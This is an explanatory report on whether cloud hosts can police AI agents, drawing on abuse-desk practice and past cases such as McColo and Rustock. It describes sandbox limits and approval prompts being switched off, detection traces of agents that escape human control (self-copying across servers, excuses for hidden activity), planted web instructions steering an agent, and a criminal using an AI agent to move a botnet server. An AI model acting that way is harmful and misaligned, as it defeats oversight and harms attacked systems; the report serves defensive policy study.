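# Cloud hosting providers as enforcers of AI agent safety

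## What a hosting provider can see and stop

A cloud hosting provider, or host, rents out servers or managed computing on which customers run their own software. Many AI agents run on these machines. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its task. When an agent breaks into a computer or floods a website with requests, the victim may have no way to find the operator, but the host has the operator's account and payment details and can turn the machine off.

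Hosts already use that power against older kinds of harm. Most keep an abuse desk, a team that receives complaints about customers and decides whether to warn, restrict or disconnect them. Spammers have long been among its main targets. A 2024 proposal from policy researchers would give companies that rent out computing power four regulatory roles, including enforcement. Whether abuse desks could enforce rules on agents as they do on spammers depends in large part on what a host can observe of an agent and how precisely it can act against one.

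### The companies around a running agent

DigitalOcean's *OpenClaw*, the American host's installation page for an open-source agent program, describes an ordinary case, a personal assistant on a small server. When the customer clicks a button, the host creates a virtual server (a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer) with the program already installed, for as little as $12 a month. The customer then chooses Anthropic, OpenAI, the intermediary OpenRouter or DigitalOcean's own Gradient service as the model provider, the company that runs the AI model. The customer next adds an API key, a secret string the model provider uses to recognise and bill the account, and then a chat app such as Telegram. At first a sandbox blocks commands and network access, so the agent can only chat. DigitalOcean explains how to lift those limits and how to switch off the approval prompts,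 since on a server without a screen "nobody's there to approve anything".

From then on the agent works in a loop. The operator sends a message asking for a cheap flight, for example. The program on the server forwards it to the model provider over an encrypted connection, along with a list of available tools. The model returns an action, such as opening a page or running a command. The program carries it out, sends back the result and waits for the next action, perhaps dozens of times. The model runs on the model provider's machines, but the visits to airline websites come from the rented server, so an airline that objects to them finds the host's address in its logs and complains to the host.

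Several other companies have some view of this loop and some power to interrupt it.

| Company | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Account and payment details, server load, the volume and destinations of traffic | The server, its address or part of its traffic |
| Upstream provider (connects the host to the rest of the internet) | Traffic volumes and addresses across the host's network | Routes to one address, or the host's whole connection |
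| Model provider | The text of every request and reply, and the account that pays | The API key or the account |
| Domain companies | The registrant of a domain name and the server it points to | The name, if the agent uses one |
| Content-delivery company (relays and protects other firms' websites) | The agent's requests to those websites, often in readable form | The agent's access to those websites |
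| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and date | Payments to the host or model provider |

The model provider has the best view of what an agent is trying to do, because the agent's commands pass through its systems as text. If it cancels the agent's API key, the agent stops choosing new actions, but the server and any programs the agent has already started keep running, and the operator can switch to another company's key. The host can stop the actions themselves, but only with coarse tools such as blocking a port or cutting off a machine. It can't stop an assistant from guessing passwords while letting it continue to book flights.

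### What a host knows without reading customer data

By renting out servers, a host learns who pays, which customer held which internet address at a given minute, how hard each processor is working, how much traffic leaves each server and where it goes. Hetzner's *Digital Services Act*, a notice the German host publishes under the European law of that name, describes automatic monitoring of packet metadata, which is data about each unit of traffic rather than its contents. Hetzner uses this monitoring to find network scans and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. The company also acts when a blacklist operator lists one of its addresses.

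This works because a scanning machine contacts thousands of others in quick succession, which is a recognisable pattern. An agent that logs in to a single system with a stolen password produces no such pattern.

Calls to a model provider are easier to spot. The server must look up the provider's domain name and connect to its address, and the host can usually observe both. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One of the four specialists interviewed for its chapter on infrastructure, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The most capable models need at least eight to sixteen specialised processors, so few companies serve them, and an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of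 those companies.

Calls to AI models give a host only weak evidence that a customer is running an agent. A translation service or a customer-support page may call the same models all day, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone proves little; only unusual scale or timing stands out. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model on its own rented processors makes no such calls, so its host would see activity much like any other machine-learning job.

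Bollinger and colleagues list twelve traces, and the one that matters most for hosts is an agent making unexpected connections or copying itself across servers. They rate this trace as highly valuable but hard for outsiders to observe without regulatory access. A host can already see this activity on its own network, but it loses sight of a copy that starts up at a competitor. Habits in how agents set up servers, such as favourite domain names or stray emojis in automated health checks, get a middling rating. Round-the-clock activity rates low because agents can easily mimic human hours, and it would be even less useful to a host because servers normally run all night. Most of the highest-rated traces, such as work far more thorough than the task required or plausible excuses for hidden activity, appear in text that the host does not read.

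The interviewees did not agree that it was worthwhile to look for technical differences between agents and people. A software engineer thought it "futile" and recommended treating agents like human suspects. A security engineer had seen years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that", though hand-written signatures of known attacks had worked better. Four interviews are limited evidence, but abuse desks have faced the problem the security engineer described for years, without any agents involved.

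Researchers have extracted much more from encrypted traffic in experiments, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gathers several of the results. Whisper Leak, a technique tested on 28 models, infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of packets. AgentPrint identifies which agent produced a stretch of traffic with an F1-score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Another benchmark reports 97.7% balanced accuracy at recognising the underlying model. According to *ANT* (2026), a dataset built for auditing agents, one reason such methods work is that bursts of traffic appear near the start of each step an agent takes.

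A host would face a harder task than the one in these experiments. If it rented out a million servers and its detector wrongly flagged 2% of those running no agent, it would have roughly 20,000 false alarms to sort through. Even a correct alarm would show only that a server was running an agent, which is not an offence. Detection would also intrude on users' privacy. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) treats the same kind of fingerprinting as an attack, in which an eavesdropper identifies which agents a person uses and infers private facts about the person from them.

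Even when traffic is encrypted in transit, a host's staff with the right access could in most cases copy a virtual server's disk and memory, because both sit on the host's hardware. On the DigitalOcean installation, that data includes an API key in a settings file and a live log. Customer contracts, privacy law and the cost of inspecting so many machines discourage hosts from looking, and some newer servers encrypt their memory to keep the host from reading it. Privacy is also a selling point, and DigitalOcean advertises that developers keep their own configuration, data and runtime environment.

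### Bare servers, managed platforms and combined providers

How much a host may inspect depends on what the customer has rented. M3AAWG's *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), a guide from an industry group that fights spam and malware, divides responsibilities by type of service. On a virtual private server, the provider supplies the hardware and operating system, while the customer controls the software and deals with abuse. In managed hosting, the provider also supplies the software, and either side may have to deal with abuse.

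DigitalOcean sells bare servers, a managed platform and access to AI models, and its *Service Terms*, as updated in October 2026, give it different powers over each. On Cloudways Velocity, a managed platform that runs customers' web applications, the company may scan an application, its content and the outside code it relies on, and may suspend the service if it detects malware or another threat. DigitalOcean also states in the terms that it does not review or control the application. Such a scan would probably miss a misbehaving agent, because the agent program is legitimate code and the harmful command may not exist until the model produces it.

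A host can see much more when it also provides the model. If the customer chose Gradient in the setup menu, the agent's requests go to DigitalOcean's own service, and the terms allow the company to monitor, scan and analyse inputs and outputs, automatically and by hand. It may keep relevant content, and it may suspend a customer once corroborated evidence and an internal review confirm a violation. If another company owns the model, DigitalOcean may also send that company information about the customer's use of it, without the content.

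What a host can see can depend on which model provider the customer picks from a menu. DigitalOcean can read the agent's prompts and the model's responses if the customer uses a Gradient key, but it sees encrypted packets if the customer uses an Anthropic or OpenAI key on the same $12 server. Any rule that required only companies that sell both hosting and model access to watch for dangerous agents would give a careful wrongdoer a reason to buy the two services separately.

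### What the terms of service forbid

A host's power to disconnect a customer rests first on its acceptable-use policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden conduct. Amazon Web Services (AWS) last changed its *Acceptable Use Policy* in July 2021. The policy has six short prohibitions and doesn't mention AI, but its ban on violating the security of any network or computer covers break-ins by programs as well as people.

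DigitalOcean's *Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in March 2026, forbids unauthorised access, probing other systems for weaknesses and, without written permission, mining cryptocurrency. A section on AI also bars customers from disabling safety mechanisms and from fully automating decisions about people's jobs, credit or housing without appropriate human oversight. Customers are responsible for anyone who uses their account, with or without permission, and DigitalOcean may suspend them even for unintentional violations, so they cannot excuse a violation by blaming an agent.

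However, the policy gives DigitalOcean the right to investigate suspected violations, not an obligation to do so. The company would probably not discover that an agent on a bare server was rejecting job applicants without human supervision unless somebody complained.

### From complaint to disconnection

The person complaining usually starts with an internet address in a log. Public registries record which company holds each block of addresses, and ARIN, the registry for North America, lists a contact for abuse of Amazon's rented servers. According to that entry, a complaint should include the source and destination addresses, the port, a short log extract and the exact time with its time zone. The time matters because addresses pass from one customer to another. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* says the company identifies the customer partly by the address active at the time of the incident.

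The desk then opens a ticket and ranks it. M3AAWG recommends five priority levels, with child exploitation at the top, followed by denial-of-service attacks and the servers that control botnets (networks of infected computers). Password-guessing is in the middle, spam is below it, and port scanning, which checks a computer for open network connections, is at the bottom. That order makes sense for a desk with thousands of tickets and few staff, but an agent looking for a way into a computer would get the least attention at the stage when stopping it would do the most good.

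For an ordinary customer, the next step is a warning. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* describe how the company reviews the report, notifies the customer and works with them to end the violation, without telling the complainant who the customer is. AWS may block or suspend a customer who does not answer within 24 hours. Hetzner sends the customer a form with a deadline, then an automatic reminder, and a member of staff checks the case before locking the address. AWS tries to disable only the resource at fault, and Hetzner often locks a single address, though it can lock an entire server.

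Permanent termination is the last step. M3AAWG advises hosts to weigh the number of offences, the customer's responsiveness, and the size of the account, so a large customer gets more leeway than a small one. But hosts should not warn the holders of fraudulent accounts or let them retrieve their data.

This notice protects customers from mistakes. In comments under the AWS help page that sets out the 24-hour limit, one customer complained that false spam reports had interrupted business, and another described months of generic answers. Two comments can't establish how often this happens, but they show how a hasty shutdown could harm a small firm. The delay is better suited to spam from a neglected website than to an agent, which Bollinger and colleagues warn could acquire computing resources in hours, where a human campaign would take weeks or months.

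### What a log line leaves open

Suppose a company reports 400 failed logins from one address between 03:10 and 03:14 UTC. If the log is genuine, it is good evidence that a particular rented server tried to get in, but several different causes would produce the same log. An AI agent on the server may have chosen to guess passwords as a step towards some harmless goal. Its operator may have ordered the attack, or run an ordinary password-guessing tool with no AI involved. An intruder may have taken over the server, or planted instructions on a web page that the agent then read and followed.

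Abuse desks had difficulty finding the cause of abuse before agents arrived. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports*, written for customers who rent its virtual servers, lists intruders, careless settings and unpatched software as the usual ways a server becomes a source of abuse. It leaves customers to find the cause by going through the logs and running processes. For an agent, the useful records would be the program's own log on the server and the model provider's record of requests and replies. The complainant has neither. On a bare server, the host does not normally open the program's log, and it cannot get the model provider's record without that provider's help.

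A host can still disconnect the server, because its terms make the customer responsible in all these cases. That is enough to enforce a rule against attacking other people's computers. To enforce a rule specific to agents, such as one requiring a person to approve certain actions, the host would need to know that an agent was running and what its operator had allowed. The complaint contains neither fact, and the customer's reply may omit them too. Hetzner keeps an address locked until the customer removes the offending content or sends an explanation, and the person who writes that explanation may be the only one who has seen the agent's log.

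## Cutting off criminal hosts: McColo and its successors

An abuse desk is useful only if the host wants to act on complaints. Customers pay a bulletproof host to ignore them, so the decision to act falls to its upstream providers. In November 2008, two upstream providers cut off McColo, a small bulletproof host in California, and about two-thirds of the world's spam stopped the same afternoon. The spam returned within months. Email-filtering companies count spam every day, so outsiders could measure how much the disconnection stopped and for how long.

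### Two years of complaints and one afternoon

McColo kept its servers in an office tower in San Jose, but the people who ran it were in Moscow, according to *Another one bytes the dust* by the anti-spam group Spamhaus. *Junk e-mail drops after providers disconnect a California firm* (Krebs, 2008), a Washington Post article, reports that researchers found McColo customers selling counterfeit medicines and fake security software. They also found at least 40 websites there that showed child sexual abuse images or collected payment for them, as well as command servers that controlled several of the largest botnets. One security company estimated that these botnets together sent roughly 75% of all spam.

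Most of that spam never passed through McColo's network. Srizbi, the largest of the botnets, was part of a mailing service that spammers could rent. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009), a study for the email-security company Cisco IronPort, explains how it worked. A spammer set up a campaign in a control panel. At least 25 servers at McColo split it into small jobs, each with message templates and a list of email addresses. Infected computers around the world fetched the jobs, sent the emails and reported the results. At its peak the service may have sent 80 billion messages a day. McColo's network carried the instructions, so a blacklist of computers that send spam would include the infected ones but miss the servers directing them.

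Researchers had been gathering evidence for about two years. Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks told Krebs that he had complained to McColo several times, and that each time the company promised to act and then moved the offending sites elsewhere on its network. Paul Ferguson, a researcher at Trend Micro, described the same "shell game" in Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008). He and nine others published their findings in a paper the day after the disconnection. Project Honey Pot had also gathered evidence by planting trap email addresses on more than 20,000 websites. It gave each visitor a different address, so when spam arrived at one, the project could tell which visitor had collected it. Krebs reported in *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (2008) that the project linked more than 30 million spam messages since June 2006 to address-collecting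 programs at McColo.

Krebs had taken the evidence to the companies that connected McColo to the internet. According to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*, the Post contacted them on Monday 10 November. Hurricane Electric, one of the two main providers, investigated, and its spokesman Benny Ng said, "Within the hour we had terminated all of our connections to them." Global Crossing, the other, also cut McColo off but declined to discuss why. Spam volume collapsed at about 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday.

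No court had ordered the upstream providers to cut McColo off, and nobody had charged the company with a crime. A federal official told Krebs privately that the authorities had been investigating McColo but found it hard to build a case that would convince a jury of its complicity. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, said that web hosts were generally not liable for what customers did, except in cases of copyright violation and child sexual abuse images. The upstream providers could stop selling McColo their service without convincing a jury, and they did so on evidence that a newspaper had shown them.

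It is less clear whether they should have done so earlier. Ng said that until the Post's report "there was no compelling overall picture". His company watched the spam blacklists, which would not have listed command servers, and it did not read customers' traffic, which he said privacy law forbids. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, did not believe this, and compared it to a motel owner who rents rooms by the hour claiming to be shocked to learn of prostitution. Several security firms had already named McColo in public, which supports Bambenek's criticism. But Ng's technical account is also sound, because an upstream provider that looked only at its own measurements would have seen a modest customer with a few busy servers. Hurricane Electric acted on evidence from people who had studied infected computers, spam traps and criminal websites, none of which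 belonged to the company.

### How far spam fell

Estimates of the drop in spam depended on where people measured it. IronPort recorded a fall of about two-thirds. At SpamCop, a spam-reporting service, volume fell from about 40 messages a second to about 10. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam from its business email service, put the fall at 70%, while Spamhaus saw about 60%. Other reports ranged from 5% to 90%.

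Spamhaus's explanation for the low figures was that many mail systems refuse connections from known infected computers before any message arrives. This step had already been stopping botnet mail, so a company that counted only the spam left after it would have missed most of the change. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a similar pattern in seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Total spam clearly fell, but the sharpest falls were in mail that crude checks had already been catching. Before the disconnection, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 emails a day because the recipient did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day.

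The effect on people's inboxes was smaller than the headline number. Adam O'Donnell of the email-security company Cloudmark told Krebs that users with very good filters probably gained nothing, while those with poor ones saw a large drop. Any count of what a host has stopped can similarly overstate the benefit, because some of the blocked activity would have failed anyway.

### How Srizbi and Rustock found new servers

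Cutting off a command server leaves the computers it controlled infected. Hundreds of thousands of machines still carried Srizbi and kept trying to contact a command server, so anyone who set up the right server where they could reach it would control them.

McColo's owners first tried to reconnect their existing servers. On Saturday 15 November a bandwidth reseller linked the machines, still in San Jose, to the network of Telia, a Swedish company. Telia cancelled the connection after complaints, within hours according to Spamhaus. By then the controllers of Rustock, another botnet, had redirected some of their infected computers to a server in Russia. The security company FireEye estimated that they had regained between 10,000 and 15,000 of about 100,000 infected computers.

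*Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) describes how Srizbi was designed to survive the loss of its host. If an infected computer couldn't reach McColo, it used a formula to generate random-looking domain names, with a new set every three days, and tried them one after another. The controllers had the same formula, so they only had to register one of those names and point it at a new server, which could be at any host in the world.

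FireEye took the malware apart, recovered the formula and began registering the domain names before the controllers could. It bought a couple of hundred but could not afford to continue, and the controllers registered the five names in the next cycle. On 25 November, two weeks after the disconnection, infected computers began connecting to servers in Estonia. The servers immediately sent them a new version of the malware containing the Estonian addresses, and then a spam campaign in Russian.

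Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet* names the new host as Starline Web Services in Tallinn. The Estonian servers lasted about 13 hours, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). About 100,000 infected machines could have reached them in that time, but nobody knew how many did. One server in Frankfurt was still running. Providers in Sweden and Estonia both acted quickly during these two weeks, although Ben Feinstein of SecureWorks had doubted that providers in other parts of the world would respond as McColo's had. The weak point was the domain names, which a small security company was paying for with its own money to keep the botnet from returning.

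The Estonian shutdown delayed the recovery of spam for a while. In January Google reported that spam had grown by 156% since November. If that growth started from the low point after McColo, spam was back to about three-quarters of its old level. IronPort saw full recovery by early February 2009, with Srizbi again sending 60% of all spam. *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009) reported that the security company Symantec saw spam return to its old volume at about the same time. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the return to the second half of March. The disconnection therefore reduced spam for three or four months, depending on whose mail one counts.

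IronPort and Google disagree about what happened next. In February Microsoft added Srizbi to the removal tool it distributes with Windows updates. The tool cleaned up nearly all the infections within weeks, and IronPort saw spam fall to its June 2007 level. Google instead saw spam grow by an average of 1.2% a day over the first quarter. Each company saw only its own customers' mail, so neither figure shows what happened to spam as a whole. But both agree that the McColo effect was gone, and Stern concluded that disconnecting command servers while leaving the infected computers alone was "demonstrably not an effective long-term method".

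### Atrivo and the hosts that followed

Investigators cited by Spamhaus say that many of McColo's command servers had come from Atrivo, another Californian host, also known as Intercage. Atrivo had lost its last connections less than two months before, but it had been harder to cut off. *Atrivo/Intercage’s disconnection briefly disrupts spam levels* (2008), a ZDNet article, reports that Atrivo had used ten different upstream providers in a year, most of which dropped it quickly.

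Spamhaus put pressure on Atrivo's only remaining upstream provider, Pacific Internet Exchange, by blacklisting a block of about a thousand of its addresses. This threatened the mail of the provider's other customers. Russell Mitchell of Intercage protested on a network operators' mailing list. His company had only six active blacklist entries left out of more than 350 over its history, he wrote, and he asked how anyone could label a provider a supporter of abuse after it had carried his traffic for so short a time (Mitchell, 2008, *Atrivo/Intercage*). Pacific Internet Exchange disconnected Atrivo on the night of 20 September. Writing for Intercage on the same list, Kacperski blamed pressure from the telecommunications firm NTT and apologised to his customers (Kacperski, 2008, *Atrivo/Intercage*).

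A San Francisco provider, UnitedLayer, took Atrivo on a few days later. *The Intercage depeering whack-a-mole game continues*, published by Softpedia, reports that Global Crossing then set up filters on its own network that made 75% of the websites at Atrivo unreachable, and that UnitedLayer kept receiving well-documented abuse reports. UnitedLayer dropped Atrivo on 25 September. Its representative Richard Donaldson thought Atrivo was genuinely trying to reform, but said "there was just too much to do". If he was right, a host that had begun to clean up lost its business without a hearing or appeal, and some of its customers had presumably done nothing wrong.

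Atrivo's criminal customers suffered less. Ferguson (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, warned the mailing list on the day of the first disconnection that many of Atrivo's address blocks had already moved elsewhere. The botnet controllers switched to other hosts within days. MarkJ (2008) reports figures from the email-security firm MessageLabs showing that spam's share of email fell by only about 8% between August and September. However, *The Washington Post* reported in October that the Storm botnet, once the source of more than 20% of all spam, appeared to have died. *The end of Storm*, a blog post quoting that report, notes that three of Storm's four command servers had been at Atrivo.

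The gains from shutting down hosts became smaller in 2009. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) describes the takedown of Real Host, a provider in Riga that researchers linked to the Cutwail botnet. Spam fell by 38% but was back to normal within days. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) puts the recovery at two days, and adds that spam returned in less than a month after the shutdown of another host, 3FN. Google called this "diminishing returns". The year before, it had suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets and perhaps sending less spam to avoid exposing a new host.

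But Atrivo's customers had also recovered within days, and that was before the McColo shutdown, so the trend is less clear than Google's phrase implies, and McColo may have been the exception. Stern attributes the size of the drop to a "critical error" by Srizbi's operators, who had put every command server in one building and on one block of addresses. If they had spread the same 25 servers evenly over five hosts, disconnecting one host would have taken down only a fifth of them.

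Security researchers also disagreed about whether disconnections were wise. Stewart expected the criminals to scatter and said his colleagues "rather like knowing where the bad activity is coming from". Spamhaus assumed that the shutdown had set back any police investigation of McColo's customers. But Jon Praed, a lawyer who had sued spammers on behalf of internet providers, argued that repeated refusals would push criminals into fewer places, where they would pay more and be easier to block. Ferguson at Trend Micro argued that each move costs criminals money and can be watched. Criminal hosting did scatter, as Stewart had expected, and moved into the networks of ordinary companies.

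### Bulletproof hosts inside ordinary ones

An upstream provider could disconnect McColo with little harm to anyone else, because investigators had found illicit activity on all four of its address blocks. It could not do the same to a large cloud company. Bulletproof hosts took advantage of this by renting servers and addresses from legitimate providers and reselling them. A complaint then goes to the legitimate company, which passes it to the reseller. The reseller promises to deal with it and moves the criminal to a server elsewhere.

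*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of this practice. The researchers looked for address blocks that a provider had assigned to a customer for the customer's own use or resale. Many of these assignments appear in public registration records called Whois. The researchers collected 25 Whois snapshots covering all of IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the internet protocol. They combined these with several blacklists and 1.5 terabytes of records showing which domain names had pointed to which addresses over time. They then used known good and bad blocks to train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases by their resemblance to old ones. In their tests, it found 98% of the malicious blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were innocent.

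Alrwais and colleagues then ran a more cautious version over the whole address space and detected about 39,000 malicious blocks. They also saw criminals moving from block to block and resellers putting used blocks back into circulation, both of which weaken blacklists. An advantage for hosts is that the method reads no customer data. It relies on patterns that a reseller would have to spend money to change, such as how often a block changes hands and what names have pointed to it. But its accuracy depends on how well the known cases represent the unknown ones, and an innocent small business on a flagged block would have good reason to object to the 1.5%.

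Dutch police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, in 2018 and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the seized databases, which recorded orders, suppliers, customers and payments. MaxiDed had become a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers from hundreds of legitimate hosts, and they offered more servers than customers wanted. If one supplier became strict, MaxiDed could sell another supplier's machines.

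Noroozian and colleagues therefore found few suppliers that could have hurt MaxiDed by refusing to serve it. Its finances looked more vulnerable. Over about seven years it took in some $3.4 million and made a profit of only about $280,000, or roughly 8%, so a modest rise in costs could have made it unprofitable. That gives some support to Praed and Ferguson, because a reseller that keeps losing servers it has already paid for may go out of business even if a disconnected customer reappears elsewhere the same day. But the evidence comes from a single company that police managed to catch, and a better-run competitor might have wider margins.

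The trade has since moved further toward short-lived rentals. *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*, by the cybercrime intelligence vendor Intel 471, describes criminals renting disposable virtual servers that blend into legitimate networks and changing addresses to stay ahead of blacklists. In another report, Intel 471 tracked one such service, sold under the name Yalishanda, across addresses at Alibaba, Google Cloud and the Russian host Selectel between 2018 and December 2020.

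### Sanctions since 2025

Governments had largely left the decision to cut off McColo to its upstream providers. In 2025 governments began putting bulletproof hosts on sanctions lists, which makes cutting them off a legal duty. An American company that rents servers to a listed firm, carries its traffic or processes its payments risks breaking the law, whatever the traffic contains.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, in February 2025, accusing it of supplying servers to the ransomware group LockBit. Dutch police seized 127 of the host's servers in Amsterdam the same week. In July the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group of St Petersburg. In November the three governments jointly sanctioned Media Land. The Treasury said that Media Land's head used the alias Yalishanda.

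On the day of the Media Land sanctions, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners abroad published *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide for network companies. It advises them to keep lists of addresses they can confidently tie to bulletproof hosts, to filter traffic from those addresses, and to check the identity of customers who want to rent infrastructure. The guide also warns that bulletproof hosts share networks with legitimate businesses, so a broad filter can block those businesses too. This was much less of a problem for Hurricane Electric when it disconnected McColo in 2008.

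Within weeks of the July sanctions, Aeza began moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, and in November the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore as a front. The European Union had sanctioned another host, Stark Industries Solutions, in May 2025, and that business also continued under new names. According to *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*, an article from the domain-name company NameOcean, Dutch financial investigators raided the renamed operation on 22 May 2026.

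The known effects are seized servers, new company names and relocated addresses. These have disrupted the hosts, and each renaming forces a host to find suppliers who have not yet recognised it. But it is hard to say whether the sanctions reduced crime or only changed where it was hosted, because ransomware victims often keep quiet and nobody has a daily count of attacks comparable to the spam figures of 2008. The sanctions also do nothing about a reseller who is not yet on any list, unless the legitimate host finds out who that reseller is.

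### The banks behind the spam

In the week of the McColo shutdown, a contributor to *McColo*, a discussion on a network security mailing list, predicted that the infected computers would be sending spam again within a week. The contributor thought only the loss of the main payment processors might slow them down, an idea that researchers tested three years later.

A spammer's income depends on very few buyers. Krebs reported a University of California study of the Storm botnet in which about one message in 12 million led to a sale, enough to bring in an estimated $7,000 to $9,000 a day. Each sale needs a domain name, a server for the shop and a bank that will accept the card payment. Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced all three in *Click Trajectories*. They followed links from three months of spam in 2010 to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and bought products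 to see where the money went.

Spam sellers could easily replace hosts and domain companies, but not banks. A few banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A shop that loses its server can rent another in minutes, but a new merchant account takes paperwork, a deposit and days or weeks of waiting, and few banks want to take on high-risk sellers. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that refusing payments to those banks would damage the trade more than going after its servers. *Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) then examined cases in which brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed merchant accounts, and some of the spam-backed sales programmes struggled to replace them.

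This is strong evidence against relying on hosts to stop spam, but it depends on spammers selling goods to people who paid by card. A ransomware group that collects cryptocurrency does not need a merchant account. An AI agent that breaks into computers and sells nothing does not need one either, though its operator has to pay for the server and often for access to a model. For agents, the supplier that is hardest to replace may be the model provider, unless a freely downloadable model is good enough for the job.

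### Six minutes in March 2026

On 23 March 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal asked an AI agent to move the command server of a small botnet. The agent had a new server running six minutes later, whereas Srizbi's operators had needed two weeks to set up in Estonia. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, which Trend Micro published in July 2026, reconstructs the move from more than 200 logs of the criminal's sessions with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

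The six minutes cover only the time from the operator's instruction, at 12:42 UTC, until the new server was running at 12:48. When the operator came back from a break at 14:20, none of the infected computers had connected. By 15:12 the agent had found that the old server was still on and interfering. The operator shut it down, and at 15:22 the agent confirmed that all the machines had reconnected. The whole move took two hours and 40 minutes, including the break.

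The botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic, whereas Srizbi had infected hundreds of thousands. Its operator moved the server because firewalls and antivirus software were blocking the old connections. No host had cut the server off, and nobody was trying to stop the move. Srizbi's controllers lost all their servers at once and then had to compete with FireEye for the domain names they needed to reach their machines. An AI agent can set up a server faster than a person, but it cannot by itself restore contact with computers that have no working address to contact. A surprise disconnection might therefore still delay a botnet's recovery by days if its controllers had prepared no fallback.

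Preparation also takes less work than it used to. The operator had the AI describe the old system in writing beforehand, and TrendAI found that everything needed to rebuild the server fitted into about five kilobytes of text. A host that gives customers 24 hours to answer a complaint, as AWS does, would give such an operator ample time to leave. Even if the host shut the server down immediately, the operator could replace it at another host the same afternoon. TrendAI advises combining any server removal with network blocking and continued monitoring for infected machines that try to reconnect. The host that removed the server can do some of this on its own network, but the infected computers and the replacement server will usually be on other networks.

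## Botnet takedowns and clean-up: Rustock and Conficker

Ending a botnet requires taking the command servers away from the controller and repairing the infected computers. Courts, police and software companies can take the servers in a day once they have prepared for it. Repair can take years. The computers' owners did nothing wrong and mostly don't know about the infection, and the companies best placed to help earn little or nothing from doing so. Both tasks are relevant to AI agents, because some harmful agents will belong to criminals and others to customers who made a mistake or lost control of their server.

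### Rustock: five hosts on one morning

Rustock had survived the McColo shutdown by moving to a server in Russia. At its height in 2010, Rustock sent 47.5% of the world's spam, according to Symantec figures in iTnews' *Microsoft details Rustock botnet takedown*. By early 2011, its controllers had spread their command servers across five hosting providers in seven American cities, as SC Media's *Microsoft prevails Rustock botnet shut down* reports. No host or upstream provider could stop it alone.

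The malware on each infected computer contained the IP addresses of its command servers, which Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) gives as the reason for seizing the servers themselves. Taking away domain names would have had little effect. The controllers could have used any surviving server to send the infected computers a new list of addresses, The Register (2011) explains, so all the servers had to be removed at once, before the controllers found out.

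Microsoft needed a court order for that but did not know whom to sue, so it filed a "John Doe" lawsuit, a case against unnamed defendants, in the federal court in Seattle. One claim was that Rustock's spam infringed Microsoft's trademarks by misusing the names Microsoft and Hotmail. The American trademark statute, the Lanham Act, lets a judge order the seizure of equipment used in an infringement, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft Goes on the Offensive, Shuts Down the Biggest E-Mail Spam Botnet* identifies this as the basis for taking the servers. Another claim, under the federal anti-spam law, required Microsoft to show that handling Rustock's mail at Hotmail cost it money. Much of the equipment belonged neither to the defendants nor to the hosts. Alex Lanstein of FireEye, the security company that had fought Srizbi, told The Register that "there was no supporting case law" for what Microsoft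 asked. The judge granted the order anyway, and the court kept the case sealed until the raids.

On the morning of 16 March 2011, two US marshals, two forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer arrived at Wholesale Internet, a host in Kansas City. Their papers allowed them to take hard drives and control parts of the company's network, and anyone who interfered risked arrest (Krebs on Security, 2011). Other teams did the same elsewhere in the country, and Dutch police acted against servers in the Netherlands.

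Symantec saw worldwide spam fall by about a third within two days. Three weeks later, the defendants failed to appear at a hearing where they could have contested the seizure, and Microsoft asked for a longer-lasting injunction, according to its *Initial Revelations and Results of the Rustock Takedown* (2011). eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that the number of infected computers nearly halved over the following months and that the botnet stayed silent. India alone still had about 100,000 active infections.

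This takedown worked better than the McColo disconnection because the controllers lost every server they could have used to redirect their machines. But the hosts contributed little except access to their buildings, and outsiders again supplied the evidence. The takedown also took weeks of legal preparation, so the approach works only against an opponent who doesn't move in that time.

### The No-IP seizure

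Three years later Microsoft used a similar secret order against two other botnets and cut off a large number of people who had nothing to do with them. The order targeted No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks. No-IP gives customers a fixed name for a computer whose internet address keeps changing, so that they can, for instance, reach a security camera at home. Malware operators used the service to keep their command servers reachable.

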